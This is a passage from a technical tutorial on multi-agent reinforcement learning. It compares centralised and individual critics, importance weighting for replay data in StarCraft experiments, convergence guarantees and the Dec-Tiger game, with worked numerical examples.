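| Player 1: A | 11 | −30 | 0 | −6.33 |
| Player 1: B | −30 | 7 | 0 | −7.67 |
| Player 1: C | 0 | 6 | 5 | 3.67 |
| Average for player 2 | −6.33 | −5.67 | 1.67 | −3.44 |

Play lasts one step, so the joint-action value $Q$ is the payoff. The last column contains player 1's own-action values $q_1$, the last row contains player 2's own-action values $q_2$, and −3.44 is the state value $V$.

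The best joint action is (A, A), worth 11. But against a random partner, A averages -6.33 and C averages 3.67, so a player who judges actions by their average results stops choosing A. The partner reasons the same way, and the more often it plays C, the less reason player 1 has to try A.

Suppose the partner plays A with probability $p$ and C otherwise. Player 1 expects $11p$ from A and $5(1-p)$ from C, so A is better when $p$ exceeds 5/16. If the partner also plays B with probability $e$, the threshold rises to $(5 + 31e)/16$. At $e = 0.1$, A is better only if the partner plays A more than half the time. Once $e$ reaches 11/47, or about 0.23, C is at least as good as A however the partner divides the remaining probability between A and C.

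### The decision process that one player faces

The same averaging works in every state of a Markov game. Average player $i$'s rewards and transitions over the other players' policies:

$$\tilde r_i(s, a_i) = \sum_{a_{-i}} \pi_{-i}(a_{-i} \mid s)\, r_i(s, a), \qquad \tilde P_i(s' \mid s, a_i) = \sum_{a_{-i}} \pi_{-i}(a_{-i} \mid s)\, P(s' \mid s, a).$$

These define, in Farina's notation, the decision process behind the best-response values in the previous section. If player $i$'s policy is fixed too, the same process gives a Bellman equation for own-action values. Start from the definition of $q_i$ as an average of $Q_i$ over the others' actions, and replace $Q_i$ by its own recursion:

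$$q_i(s, a_i) = \tilde r_i(s, a_i) + \gamma \sum_{s'} \tilde P_i(s' \mid s, a_i)\, V_i(s').$$

Under a product profile, $V_i(s')$ is the average of $q_i(s', \cdot)$ over player $i$'s own policy, so

$$q_i(s, a_i) = \tilde r_i(s, a_i) + \gamma \sum_{s'} \tilde P_i(s' \mid s, a_i) \sum_{a_i'} \pi_i(a_i' \mid s')\, q_i(s', a_i').$$

In the investment game, suppose that player 2 invests with probability 1/2 in state 0. Player 1 then reaches state 1 with probability 1/6 if it does not invest and 1/2 if it does. With the values found earlier, 1.25 for state 0 and 3.125 for state 1,

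$$q_1(0, 0) = 0.8\left[\tfrac16 \times 3.125 + \tfrac56 \times 1.25\right] = 1.25, \qquad q_1(0, 1) = -0.5 + 0.8\left[\tfrac12 \times 3.125 + \tfrac12 \times 1.25\right] = 1.25.$$

Both agree with the joint-action values, which were 1 if player 2 does not invest and 1.5 if it does, whatever player 1 does.

The Bellman equation for $q_i$ holds under three conditions on the other players, in addition to player $i$'s own policy being stationary:

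- Their policies are fixed. If the partner in the Climb Game switches from random play to always playing A, $q_1(A)$ jumps from −6.33 to 11 although the rules haven't changed. Garrido-Merchán points out that researchers often justify single-agent algorithms by treating other players as part of the environment, which is exact when those players are frozen and fails when they are learning too. The StarCraft section deals with policies that change during learning.
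- Their policies depend only on the current state, for the same reason as with best responses. If they also depend on the time step, the averaged rewards and transitions need a time index.
- They randomise independently of player $i$. Under a correlated profile the equation with $V_i(s')$ still holds, but $V_i$ need not be the average of $q_i$, so the last step fails.

When the conditions hold, player $i$ can learn $q_i$ without observing the other players' actions, because the rewards and next states that it experiences already have the right averages. However, it can't learn this way that the −6.33 for A is an average that includes a payoff of 11.

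### Two critics with the same expected gradient

A natural remedy is to give the learning algorithm everyone's actions. *Actor-critic* methods train a policy, called the actor, using a learned value estimate, called the critic. The critic is needed only during training, so it can use information that the players won't have when they act. *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (Amato, 2024) describes this arrangement as the main policy-gradient approach to cooperative games with centralised training. An *individual critic* estimates $q_i$, and a *centralised critic* estimates $Q_i$ from the joint action.

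Let $\theta_i$ be the parameters of player $i$'s policy and $d(s)$ the discounted number of visits to state $s$. The gradient of player $i$'s expected return, which is the direction in which a small change of $\theta_i$ raises it fastest, is

$$\sum_s d(s) \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\; Q_i(s, a)\, \nabla_{\theta_i} \log \pi_i(a_i \mid s).$$

The factor $\nabla \log \pi_i$, called the score, points in the direction that makes the chosen action more likely. It depends only on player $i$'s action, so we can sum over the other players' actions first. This turns $Q_i(s, a)$ into $q_i(s, a_i)$, so the two critics give the same expected gradient.

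Lyu and colleagues prove this for common-payoff games with hidden information, where each player acts on its own history of observations and actions. Their lemma states that an individual value is the conditional average of the joint one,

$$q_i(h_i, a_i) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,Q(h, a) \mid h_i, a_i\,\right],$$

where $h_i$ is player $i$'s history and $h$ collects the histories of all players. The proof substitutes the right-hand side into the Bellman equation for individual values and checks that it satisfies the equation. That equation has only one solution, so the two sides are equal. The theorem on gradients follows in one line, as above. Both results assume exact critics.

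If each player in the Climb Game uses a *softmax* policy, with one parameter per action and probabilities proportional to the exponentials of the parameters, the gradient for an action is its probability times the difference between its own-action value and $V$. At uniform play, player 1's gradients are −0.96 for A, −1.41 for B and 2.37 for C. A centralised critic stores the 11 for (A, A), but averaging over its nine entries gives the same three gradients, so it also pushes player 1 away from A.

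Lyu and colleagues trained both kinds of learner on the game 50 times each. Both settled on (C, C), worth 5, while a single controller that chose both actions always found (A, A). Researchers call such a trap a *shadowed equilibrium*. Here (C, C) is not strictly an equilibrium, because player 2 could get 6 by switching to B. The learners probably stayed there because the softmax gradient for an action shrinks with its probability, and by then both players rarely chose B.

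The same thing happened in Move Box, a grid world in which two players must push a box together to a near target worth 10 or a far one worth 100. With either critic, the players chose the near target. Players trained with a critic that sees only the state did reach the far target. That critic's gradient can be biased when players act on their memories, as the Dec-Tiger section explains, and in this game the bias may have helped.

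### Why the variances differ

Learning algorithms estimate the gradient from samples of play, weighting the score of each sampled action by the critic's value. The two estimates have the same mean, but with exact critics the centralised one is at least as noisy. Adding up the variances of all components, the difference is

$$\mathrm{Var}[\text{centralised}] - \mathrm{Var}[\text{individual}] = \mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{Var}\big(Q(s, a) \mid s, a_i\big)\, \big\|\nabla_{\theta_i} \log \pi_i(a_i \mid s)\big\|^2\right].$$

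The means are equal, so they cancel when we subtract the variances, which leaves the difference of the mean squares. For each action of player $i$, the mean of $Q^2$ minus $q_i^2$ is the variance of $Q$ over the other players' actions. An individual critic has already averaged over those actions, but with a centralised critic their randomness enters the policy update.

Lyu and colleagues illustrate this with a breakfast game. Cereal with milk gives a reward of 3, pickles with vodka give 1, and the other combinations give 0. If the partner picks the drink at random, an individual critic always gives cereal a value of 1.5, while a centralised critic gives it 3 or 0, depending on the drink. On average, both critics move the policy towards cereal. In training, the centralised critic's values for cereal kept fluctuating even after it had converged.

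Hidden information adds a second source of noise, because a centralised critic's value also changes with what the other players have observed. In the Guess Game, each player sees a private random bit and tries to match the other's. The reward is 10 if both succeed, −10 if both fail, and 0 otherwise. No player can do better than guess, so the individual value is always 0, but the centralised value has a variance of 50.

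For the Climb Game at uniform play, we can compute the variance of each estimate of player 1's gradient exactly. The table also includes estimates that subtract a *baseline*, a number that does not depend on player 1's action. Subtracting a baseline leaves the expected gradient unchanged because the average score is zero.

| Weight on the sampled action's score | Weight after (A, A) | Total variance |
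|---|---|---|
| Joint-action value $Q$ | 11 | 141.9 |
| $Q$ minus the state value $V$ | 14.44 | 134.0 |
| $Q$ minus the counterfactual baseline | 17.33 | 125.3 |
| Own-action value $q_1$ | −6.33 | 16.4 |
| $q_1$ minus the state value $V$ | −2.89 | 8.5 |

Every row has the same mean gradient. After (A, A), the first three weights reward player 1 for choosing A and the last two penalise it. If the partner plays B, the first three weights penalise A by 24 to 30. On average, these penalties outweigh the rewards for A.

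However, the theorem's advantage for individual critics may not carry over to practice. Lyu and colleagues' algorithms learn state values rather than action values, and weight the score by the sampled reward plus the discounted value of the next state, minus the value of the current one. In the Climb Game both critics learn the same state value, −3.44, so both weights equal the payoff received plus 3.44. This is the second row of the table, where the variance is 134.0 for either critic. The two methods can differ only in games with several steps or with private observations, where the individual and centralised state values are different functions.

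Their other experiments, mostly with 20 runs per method, are consistent with this. The two kinds of critic performed about equally on most tasks, including predator and prey, box pushing and StarCraft combat, but centralised critics were less stable in a few. In navigation tasks where players must avoid colliding, some runs with a centralised critic did not reliably reach the best solution, while runs with individual critics did. In Capture Target, where players must catch a moving target at the same time, enlarging the grid from 6×6 to 12×12 hurt the centralised critic more.

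### The counterfactual baseline

The *counterfactual baseline* in the table comes from COMA, a 2018 method by Foerster and colleagues and one of the first with a centralised critic. It averages over player $i$'s own action while holding the others' actions fixed:

$$b_i(s, a_{-i}) = \sum_{a_i'} \pi_i(a_i' \mid s)\; Q_i\big(s, (a_i', a_{-i})\big).$$

The baseline $b_i(s, a_{-i})$ averages over player $i$'s own action and holds the other players' actions fixed, the reverse of $q_i$. The weight $Q_i(s, a) - b_i(s, a_{-i})$ is the value of the joint action taken minus the value player $i$ could have expected from its own policy, given what the others did. In a two-player game with a common payoff, player 1's baseline is player 2's own-action value. In the Climb Game, the last row of the payoff table therefore gives player 1's baseline, which is −6.33 if the partner played A, −5.67 if it played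 B and 1.67 if it played C.

The baseline leaves the expected gradient unchanged because it does not depend on player $i$'s own action. How much noise it removes depends on the game. In the investment game, with each player investing half the time, player 2's investment adds 0.5 to player 1's return whatever player 1 does. The baseline is 1.5 when player 2 invests and 1 otherwise. It equals $Q_1$ in both cases, so every weight is 0. This is correct because player 1 is indifferent, and the estimate has no variance. In the Climb Game, the partner's action changes which of player 1's actions is best. Subtracting one number per partner action cannot remove that dependence, and the variance falls only from 141.9 to 125.3.

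Averaging over the other players' actions as well reduces the variance to 8.5. Anyone who has an accurate centralised critic and knows the policies can compute this average by direct summation, but with $n$ players and $k$ actions each, the sum has $k^{n-1}$ terms for each of a player's own actions.

### Which critic is easier to learn

The critics so far have been exact, but the strongest argument for centralised critics is that they can be easier to learn. Payoffs in the Climb Game are deterministic, so a centralised critic can be learned from one play of each of the nine joint actions. An individual critic must average over the partner's random actions. Against a random partner, the payoff from A has a variance of about 300, so estimating $q_1(A)$ with a standard error of 1 takes about 300 plays of A. When the partner's policy changes, the nine joint payoffs remain correct, but the individual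 critic must be estimated again. In games with several steps this advantage is only partial, because joint-action values include future rewards that also depend on the players' policies.

However, a centralised critic's input grows with every player added, and training it requires a simulator or some other way to collect every player's data. Lyu and colleagues conclude that the choice is a trade-off, because the critics that in theory give the least noisy policy updates tend to be the hardest to learn accurately.

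Recent results are mixed. *CoRe-MARL* (2026) compares two versions of proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used policy-gradient method, on a cooperative redistribution task. MAPPO, which has a centralised critic, averaged −5.68 over the last 100 of 30,000 training episodes, against −17.81 for IPPO, which has individual critics. The gap was smaller on validation cases at the final checkpoint, where MAPPO provided 11.4% more service. The comparison covers one application and does not separate easier critic learning from other effects of centralisation.

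*Structured Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) supports critics between the two extremes, where each player's critic uses the states and actions of only some of the players. If this partial critic and a fully centralised one are both unbiased, the partial one gives a policy gradient with lower total variance.

McAlinden, Wang and colleagues (2026) show in *Centralized Critics for N-Agent Ad Hoc Teamwork* that more information can also reduce variance. They study teams in which some players are learning and the others follow fixed policies that the learners don't know. They use two critics that are centralised over the learners, only one of which also receives the histories of the teammates with fixed policies.

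In their example, two learners and four teammates each choose 0 or 1, and everyone receives 1 if all six choices match. The teammates share a hidden tendency that lasts the whole episode and is equally likely to favour 0 or 1. If it favours 0, each teammate plays 0 with probability 0.9. If it favours 1, each plays 1 with probability 0.75. The learners both play 0 with probability 0.8 and both play 1 otherwise. When both play 0, the critic without the teammates' histories subtracts an average reward of 0.296, and the resulting estimate has a variance of 0.221. The critic with the histories can infer the tendency, so it subtracts 0.525 when the teammates favour 0 and 0.067 when they favour 1, which lowers the variance to 0.124.

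This doesn't contradict Lyu and colleagues' theorem, which covers the case where the weight is the critic's value, so any dependence on the other players adds noise. In the teamwork example, the weight is a sampled reward that already contains the teammates' randomness, and a better-informed baseline can cancel part of it. If the algorithm uses the same sampled return with either critic, the better-informed baseline reduces the noise only if the correlation between the action value and the baseline exceeds $\sigma_V / (2\sigma_Q)$, where $\sigma_Q$ and $\sigma_V$ are their standard deviations across teammates' histories. This condition tends to hold for actions that the policy often chooses and to fail for rare ones.

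McAlinden and colleagues also tested the two critics with two learning algorithms. In Stag Hunt, a grid world where catching a stag takes at least two players, the extra histories improved one algorithm's results with all four kinds of teammate, and the improvement was significant for three. In a StarCraft combat scenario, the extra histories significantly improved the other algorithm's results with all five kinds of teammate, but made no significant difference to the first.

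*GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Fan and Farina, 2026) uses a centralised critic to average over future actions in competitive games. PPO usually uses generalised advantage estimation (GAE), which adds up the one-step errors $r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$ along the sampled play, with smaller weights on later steps. Even if $V$ is exact, these errors are not zero when players randomise between actions of different value. This randomness usually fades as the policy improves in a single-agent problem, but it remains in games such as poker because equilibrium play is random.

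Their method learns joint-action values and replaces each error by

$$r_i(s, a) + \gamma \sum_{a'} \pi(a' \mid s')\, Q_i(s', a') - Q_i(s, a).$$

They split simultaneous moves into a sequence of hidden single moves and treat chance as another player, so $s$ and $a$ determine $s'$. The expression then equals the difference between the two sides of the Bellman equation for $Q_i$, which is zero on every sampled path if the critic is exact. The only remaining noise comes from errors in the critic.

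On three mid-sized games, with five runs per method, their algorithm's *exploitability* (the average amount a player could gain by deviating) was more than 15% lower than that of every baseline, including IPPO and MAPPO. It used about 5% more computation. In the card game Dou Dizhu, it beat PerfectDou, the previous best program, by an average of 0.152 points per deal over 100,000 deals. MAPPO also has a centralised critic, so centralisation alone doesn't explain the gain over it. The main difference from MAPPO is that the algorithm learns action values and explicitly averages over the players' choices.

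The averaging is practical only if each decision has few options. Fan and Farina break every Dou Dizhu move into smaller steps, which reduces the largest number of options from 27,472 to 35.

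## StarCraft combat: learning values from data an earlier profile produced

The calculations so far used known rules, and the gradient comparisons in the Climb Game assumed exact critics. A learning player usually starts with neither, and has to estimate values from the states, actions and rewards it observes. It can still use the Bellman equation by replacing an average it doesn't know with samples. But the samples have to come from the distribution that defines the average, and players who are all learning keep changing the profile that produces the samples.

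### Temporal-difference learning

Suppose the players take joint action $a$ in state $s$, player $i$ receives reward $r_i$, and the game moves to $s'$. *Temporal-difference learning* moves the current estimate a fraction $\alpha$ of the way towards a target built from this one step:

$$Q_i(s,a) \leftarrow Q_i(s,a) + \alpha\Big[\, r_i + \gamma \sum_{a'} \pi(a' \mid s')\, Q_i(s',a') - Q_i(s,a) \Big].$$

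The term in square brackets is the *temporal-difference error*. The target is the right-hand side of the Bellman equation for $Q_i$, with one sampled next state replacing the environmental average. The player still computes the behavioural average as a sum over the next joint action $a'$, using the profile it wants to evaluate.

In the investment game with private coins, $V(0) = 1.25$ and $V(1) = 3.125$. When only player 1 invests in state 0, player 1's target is $-0.5 + 0.8 \times 3.125 = 2$ if the game reaches state 1 and 0.5 if it doesn't. These targets occur with probabilities 1/3 and 2/3, so they average 1, the true value. The errors of +1 and −0.5 have mean zero when the estimates are exact. When the estimates are wrong, the mean error is the difference between the two sides of the Bellman equation, so on average each update is a partial step of iterative policy evaluation for one entry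 of the table.

With a constant $\alpha$ the estimate would keep fluctuating. Under the usual conditions, which go back to Robbins and Monro (1951), the step sizes must add up to infinity, so that learning doesn't stop too early, and their squares must have a finite sum, so that the effect of the noise shrinks to zero. A step size of $1/k$ at the $k$-th update meets both conditions.

### What a stored record still represents

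Play can be slow or expensive, so many algorithms store past steps in a *replay buffer* and train on each step many times. The buffer then contains data from earlier profiles. In *Distributed Policy Evaluation Under Multiple Behavior Strategies*, Macua, Chen and colleagues (2013) call the policy being evaluated the target policy. Learning about it from data collected with a different policy, the behaviour policy, is *off-policy* learning.

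A record $(s, a, r, s')$ that contains the full joint action stays valid when the profile changes, because the reward and the odds of the next state depend only on $s$ and $a$. Only the average over next actions must use the profile under evaluation, and the target above recomputes it at every update. *Revisiting Critic Estimation in Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2026) makes the same point for a single learner, and adds that it does not hold for targets that sum several recorded rewards, because the old policy chose the actions at the later steps.

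By contrast, a record $(s, a_i, r_i, s')$ that contains only the player's own action depends on how the partner was behaving when it was collected. Suppose both investors have been investing half the time in state 0, and player 2 then stops. In player 1's old records, the game reaches state 1 one-sixth of the time when player 1 doesn't invest and half the time when player 1 does. The true chances are now 0 and 1/3.

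| Player 1's data in state 0 | $q_1$ of not investing | $q_1$ of investing | $V_1(0)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| All from before player 2 stopped | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Half from before, half from after | 0.806 | 0.861 | 0.833 |
| All from after player 2 stopped | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.3125 |

Player 1's value falls from 1.25 to 0.3125 although its own policy has not changed. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) treats this instability as the main difference between learning alone and learning among other learners. Old data would also make player 1's actions look equally good, when investing is now better by 0.125. A buffer with equal parts old and new data gives the value of playing against a partner who invests a quarter of the time, which the partner never did under either policy.

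With full records, player 1 could find the correct values without playing another step. The old data cover all four joint actions in state 0. Under the new profile, (0, 0) is worth 0.25, (1, 0) is worth 0.375, (0, 1) is worth 0.875 and (1, 1) is worth 1. Player 2 no longer invests, so player 1 averages the values for (0, 0) and (1, 0) and gets 0.3125. To do this, player 1 needs a table of joint-action values and must know player 2's current policy.

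The problem arises because the players affect each other. Macua and colleagues study a case where they don't. Their example is a water purification plant in which each device controls its own tank. The devices follow different policies and share what they learn, but no device's policy can affect another's tank.

### Importance weights

If player 1 wants to keep the smaller table of own-action values, it can reweight the old data instead. Suppose that profile $\beta$ produced the records and we want an average under $\pi$. For any quantity $f$ that depends on the joint action,

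$$\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\, f(a) = \sum_a \beta(a \mid s)\, \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\beta(a \mid s)}\, f(a).$$

Multiplying each record by the ratio $\pi/\beta$, its *importance weight*, therefore turns an average over the old data into an average under the new profile, as long as $\beta$ sometimes takes every joint action that $\pi$ takes. If the players randomise independently, the weight is a product over players:

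$$w = \prod_j \frac{\pi_j(a_j \mid s)}{\beta_j(a_j \mid s)}.$$

An own-action value takes the player's own action as given, so its product runs over only the other players. In the example, records in which player 2 invested get weight 0, and the others get weight 2. After an investment by player 1, the weighted chance of reaching state 1 is $\tfrac12 \times 2 \times \tfrac13 = \tfrac13$, which is correct, but the estimate uses only half of the records.

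The average weight is always 1, so the mean squared weight measures how uneven the weights are. Suppose each player invests with probability 0.9 in the evaluated profile and 0.5 in the data. One player's mean squared weight is

$$\frac{0.9^2}{0.5} + \frac{0.1^2}{0.5} = 1.64.$$

The players' draws are independent, so their mean squared weights multiply, giving $1.64^2 \approx 2.7$ for two players and $1.64^{10} \approx 141$ for ten. A common rule of thumb divides the number of records by the mean squared weight, so 1,000 ten-player records are about as informative as seven records from the new profile. All ten players invest in 35% of play under the new profile, but in only one of every 1,024 old records.

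*DOP* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2020) identifies this exponential growth with the number of players as a main obstacle to reusing data. The same growth occurs over time, because a weight covering ten steps of one player is a product of ten ratios, just like a weight covering one step of ten players. *Breaking the Curse of Horizon* (2018) gives an exact formula for the growth over time in a one-player example.

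The weighting method causes the loss, since the data may still contain the information. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) points out that a moderately large dataset of uniformly random play can be enough to evaluate any policy accurately, even though importance weights over whole trajectories have exponential variance. Temporal-difference learning with full joint actions needs no weights for its one-step target.

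Which part of the update the weight multiplies also matters. *Importance Sampling Placement in Off-Policy Temporal-Difference Algorithms* (Graves and Ghiassian, 2022) compares weighting only the target with weighting the whole temporal-difference error. If every target equals the current estimate, 1.25, weighting the whole error always gives zero, while weighting only the target gives $1.25w - 1.25$, which is zero on average but fluctuates with $w$. Weighting the whole error also did better in the paper's experiments, which covered a wide range of algorithms.

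### The StarCraft experiment

StarCraft is a strategy video game in which players command armies. *Stabilising Experience Replay for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Foerster, Nardelli and colleagues, 2017) used small StarCraft battles to test two remedies for outdated records. Three marines fought three others, or five fought five, with the game's built-in program controlling the enemy. A separate learner controlled each friendly marine. Each learner saw a square of the map around its marine and could make it move, attack, stop or do nothing. All the marines on a team received the same reward, which was the damage they dealt plus, at the end, their remaining health.

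The marines used independent Q-learning, in which each learner estimates the values of its own actions and treats its teammates as part of the environment. Q-learning replaces the average over the learner's own next action with a maximum, so it estimates the value of a best response to the teammates. The average over the teammates' actions comes from the data, as in the investment example. Earlier work had used short replay buffers or none, which wastes data.

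One remedy was importance weighting. Each record stored the probability that the teammates had given to their actions at the time. In training, the learner multiplied the record's loss by the teammates' current probability of those actions divided by the stored one. This correction is exact if every learner sees the full state, but approximate with partial views, because the teammates' policies also affect which observations they make. Foerster and colleagues clipped the weights to the range from 0.01 to 2 to limit the variance, which brings back some bias. In the ten-player example, a record in which a player's nine teammates all invested should get a weight of 198 but would get 2.

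The other remedy was a *fingerprint*, a code added to each observation to show roughly when in training it was recorded. The code was a string of bits, with one bit flipped at fixed intervals, so nearby stages of training had similar codes. With this input, a network can learn different values for different stages instead of averaging over all the teammates' past policies. The shared-coin example restored the Bellman equation in the same way, by adding the result of a single toss to the state.

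The learners' networks carried a memory from step to step. Foerster and colleagues varied the size of this memory (16 or 128 units) and trained it on either whole battles or stretches of ten steps. The main results, which the paper reports mostly as learning curves, were:

- In three-against-three battles with the small memory, learners did poorly both with uncorrected replay and without replay, and their scores fell in the second half of training. Importance weights improved the results. Fingerprints helped less, probably because the small network could not represent many different sets of values.
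- With the large memory and whole battles, uncorrected replay worked, scoring about 14 points. The learners could tell from what they had seen whether a record came from early or late in training, since early teammates moved almost at random.
- With the large memory and ten-step stretches, uncorrected replay scored under 10. Both remedies improved on it.
- In five-against-five battles, every method did well even with the small memory. When the researchers hid teammates' positions and used ten-step stretches, fingerprints did better than all the other methods.

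A simpler time stamp, consisting of the episode number and the exploration rate, made training unstable. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still recommends fingerprints for replay with several learners. It suggests using the training iteration or the exploration rate as the stamp, which is close to the version that failed in 2017.

The experiment covers two battle sizes in one game, so it does not establish that either remedy works in general. It does support the diagnosis, because replay worked only when the learner could identify which teammates had produced a record.

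### Later methods

Later work took two directions. One was to correct old data more carefully over several steps. These methods add later temporal-difference errors to the target, each multiplied by one coefficient per intervening step. If the critic takes the joint action as input, each error has mean zero at the exact values, whichever profile the action came from. The exact values therefore satisfy the multi-step equation for any coefficients. The coefficients affect only the noise and the speed of learning.

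The following table gives the coefficient for one later step under the same two profiles as before, with investing probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5.

| Players | Full ratio, mean square | Ratio capped at 1, average | Tree backup, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.64 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 2.69 | 0.44 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 141 | 0.125 | 0.001 |

*Tree backup* multiplies by the evaluated profile's probability of the recorded action, without dividing by the old profile's probability. It has low variance, but with ten players almost nothing from later steps reaches the target, even when the two profiles are identical and no correction is needed. *Multi-Agent Cross-Entropy Method with Monotonic Nonlinear Critic Decomposition* (2025) gives this as a reason to replace tree backup with Retrace, which caps the ratio of the evaluated profile's probability to the old profile's at 1. *Ensemble-MIX* (2025) makes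 the same replacement.

All these methods also average over every next joint action. Wang and colleagues made this practical by modelling the team's joint-action value as a weighted sum of one critic per player. With ten players and five actions each, the average then has 50 terms instead of 9,765,625. They still mixed tree backup with updates on fresh data, because tree backup's coefficients shrink so quickly.

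*Generalized Per-Agent Advantage Estimation for Multi-Agent Policy Optimization* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026) applies weights to policy-gradient learning, which normally discards old data. Each player directly learns the counterfactual baseline that COMA computes from joint-action values. The method truncates the weights twice so that they stay sensitive to changes in the player's own policy without being dominated by changes in the other players' policies. In a simulated three-marine battle where one marine sometimes stopped for no reason, the version that reused old data penalised that marine more strongly than the alternatives did.

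The other approach was to stop storing old data. *Simplifying Deep Temporal Difference Learning* (Gallici, Fellows and colleagues, 2024), co-written by Jakob Foerster, the lead author of the StarCraft experiment, introduces a method called PQN. It runs many copies of the game in parallel on a graphics processor, trains on the latest steps from all of them, and then discards those steps. The training data therefore come from roughly the current policy, rather than reflecting an average of all past policies as data from a large buffer do. Normalising the network's internal signals keeps learning stable, and the paper proves that temporal-difference learning converges with sufficiently wide normalised networks and a small penalty on large weights.

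On nine maps of SMAX, a fast simulator of StarCraft-like combat, the multi-agent version of PQN outperformed MAPPO and QMIX, a standard method that uses a replay buffer. In the hardest scenarios it learned to coordinate in about 10 minutes, while QMIX took an hour. With 20 or more units, a replay buffer could fill all the memory of a typical 10-gigabyte graphics processor.

This does not prove that outdated data held the older methods back, because PQN differs from them in several ways. In one test, a version of PQN with a buffer of a million steps reached the same final score but took about six times as long. The approach also needs a fast simulator. Its multi-agent version models the team's value as a sum of individual values, which cannot represent the payoffs of the Climb Game. Any such sum gives (A, A) and (B, B) the same total payoff as (A, B) and (B, A), but the totals in the game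 are 18 and −60.

### Tracking a moving profile

Even without a buffer, an estimate is based on past play, so it always lags behind the current profile. The lag can be small if the profile changes slowly. In the investment game, if player 2's investing probability falls from 0.5 to 0.49, player 1's $V(0)$ falls by only 0.015.

D'Andrea and Light turn this into a theorem about an actor-critic algorithm that learns from a single continuing run of play. Each player keeps a table of joint-action values and a table of state values. It sees the state, everyone's actions, its own reward and the next state, but not the other players' policies. After each step it makes two updates:

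$$\begin{aligned}
Q_i(s,a) &\leftarrow (1-\alpha)\, Q_i(s,a) + \alpha\,\big(r_i + \gamma V_i(s')\big), \\
V_i(s) &\leftarrow (1-\eta)\, V_i(s) + \eta \sum_{a_i'} \pi_i(a_i' \mid s)\, Q_i\big(s, (a_i', a_{-i})\big).
\end{aligned}$$

In the update of $Q_i$, the sampled next state replaces the average over possible next states. In the update of $V_i$, the player averages exactly over its own policy, but uses the others' observed actions in place of an average over their policies, so it never needs to know those policies. A no-regret learning rule then uses the same $Q$ values as feedback to adjust the player's policy in the state just visited.

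The guarantee has three main conditions:

- Under uniformly random play, the game can get from any state to any other. The investment game satisfies this.
- Players mix some uniformly random exploration into their policies, and the amount shrinks to zero slowly. Without it, some joint actions might never occur, and their values would stay wrong.
- Policies change more slowly than values. At the $n$-th update, the value step is proportional to $n^{-b}$ and the policy step to $n^{-c}$, with $\tfrac12 < b < c < 1$. With $b = 0.6$, $c = 0.9$ and equal constants, the policy step at the 10,000th update is about 16 times smaller.

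The proof divides play into blocks. Within a block, the updates shrink the error by a fixed fraction, as in iterative policy evaluation. Changes in the profile, sampling noise and exploration add error, but these additions vanish over time. The largest error therefore goes to zero with probability 1, even if the policies never settle. The long-run record of play then approaches the set of Markov Bayes coarse correlated equilibria, which are based on a lottery over profiles.

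The guaranteed speed is low. With suitable exploration, the expected error, averaged over the first $T$ steps, shrinks at least as fast as $T^{-r}$ for any

$$r < \frac{1}{2N(d+1) + 4},$$

where $N$ is the number of players and $d$ is the largest number of steps needed to get from one state to another under random play. In the two-player investment game, $d = 1$ and the limit on $r$ is 1/12, so halving the bound takes more than 4,000 times as much play. With ten players it takes more than $10^{13}$ times as much. The number of players enters because a rare joint action may need every player to explore at the same moment, which multiplies small probabilities as importance weights multiply ratios. The bound covers the worst case, and actual learning may be faster.

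If play can restart, D'Andrea and Light give a faster guarantee. All players keep their policies fixed for a whole episode, then each adjusts its own policy using only its own rewards. Every return then comes from a single profile, so the evaluation has no lag to correct. The players' average gain from switching to a fixed action in each state shrinks at least as fast as the inverse cube root of the number of episodes, so halving this bound takes eight times as many episodes. The bound also grows in proportion to the number of players.

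Neither algorithm guarantees a Nash equilibrium. Donmez, Arslantas and Sayin (2026), in *Actor-Dual-Critic Dynamics for Zero-sum and Identical-Interest Stochastic Games*, prove convergence to approximate Nash equilibria, but only in two-player zero-sum games and in games where all players have the same reward. Each player sees only its own actions and rewards, and updates its own-action values fastest, its policy more slowly, and its state values slowest. It divides the update for each own-action value by the action's probability, so that the values of rarely chosen actions are learned as fast on average as those of common ones. Because the state values barely change while the action values and policies adjust, the players face nearly fixed one-shot games, much as in value iteration.

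The remaining error is proportional to the exploration rate, which stays constant. When the players share a reward, the equilibrium they reach may not be the best one. In the Climb Game, (B, B) is also a Nash equilibrium, but it has a reward of 7 instead of 11.

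## Dec-Tiger: values when players remember what the state does not show

The Bellman equation for a fixed profile assumes that the players' choices depend only on the state, but in the StarCraft battles each marine saw only part of the map. Dec-Tiger is a small game in which no player sees the state. Nair and colleagues introduced it in 2003, and Lyu and colleagues use it to show what goes wrong with a value function that takes only the state as input.

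A tiger is behind the left or the right door, with probability 1/2 each, and it never moves. The state is the tiger's position. Two players share every reward, and at each step each player listens, opens the left door or opens the right door. A player who listens hears the tiger on the correct side 85% of the time, independently of the other player. The game ends when either player opens a door.

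| Joint action | Reward to the team |
|---|---|
| Both listen | −2 |
| Both open the safe door | 20 |
| Both open the tiger's door | −50 |
| They open different doors | −100 |
| One opens the safe door, the other listens | 9 |
| One opens the tiger's door, the other listens | −101 |

The players can't tell each other what they heard, so each acts on its own history of actions and observations. A joint history consists of both players' histories. A game like this, with hidden states and a common reward, is called a *decentralised partially observable Markov decision process*, or Dec-POMDP.

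Lyu and colleagues evaluate a simple policy in which each player listens twice, then opens the door on the side where it heard the tiger less often. If it heard the tiger once on each side, it tosses a private coin to choose a door. They use $\gamma = 1$, which is harmless here because the game always ends at the third step.

### The value of listening, computed two ways

A player hears the correct side twice with probability 0.7225 and one of each with probability 0.255. It therefore opens the safe door with probability $0.7225 + 0.255/2 = 0.85$. (A single listen would also give 0.85, so under this policy the second listen is wasted.) Given the tiger's position, the two players' choices are independent, so the expected reward from opening is

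$$0.7225 \times 20 + 0.0225 \times (-50) + 0.255 \times (-100) = -12.175.$$

Two listens cost 4, so the value at the start is $-2 - 2 - 12.175 = -16.175$.

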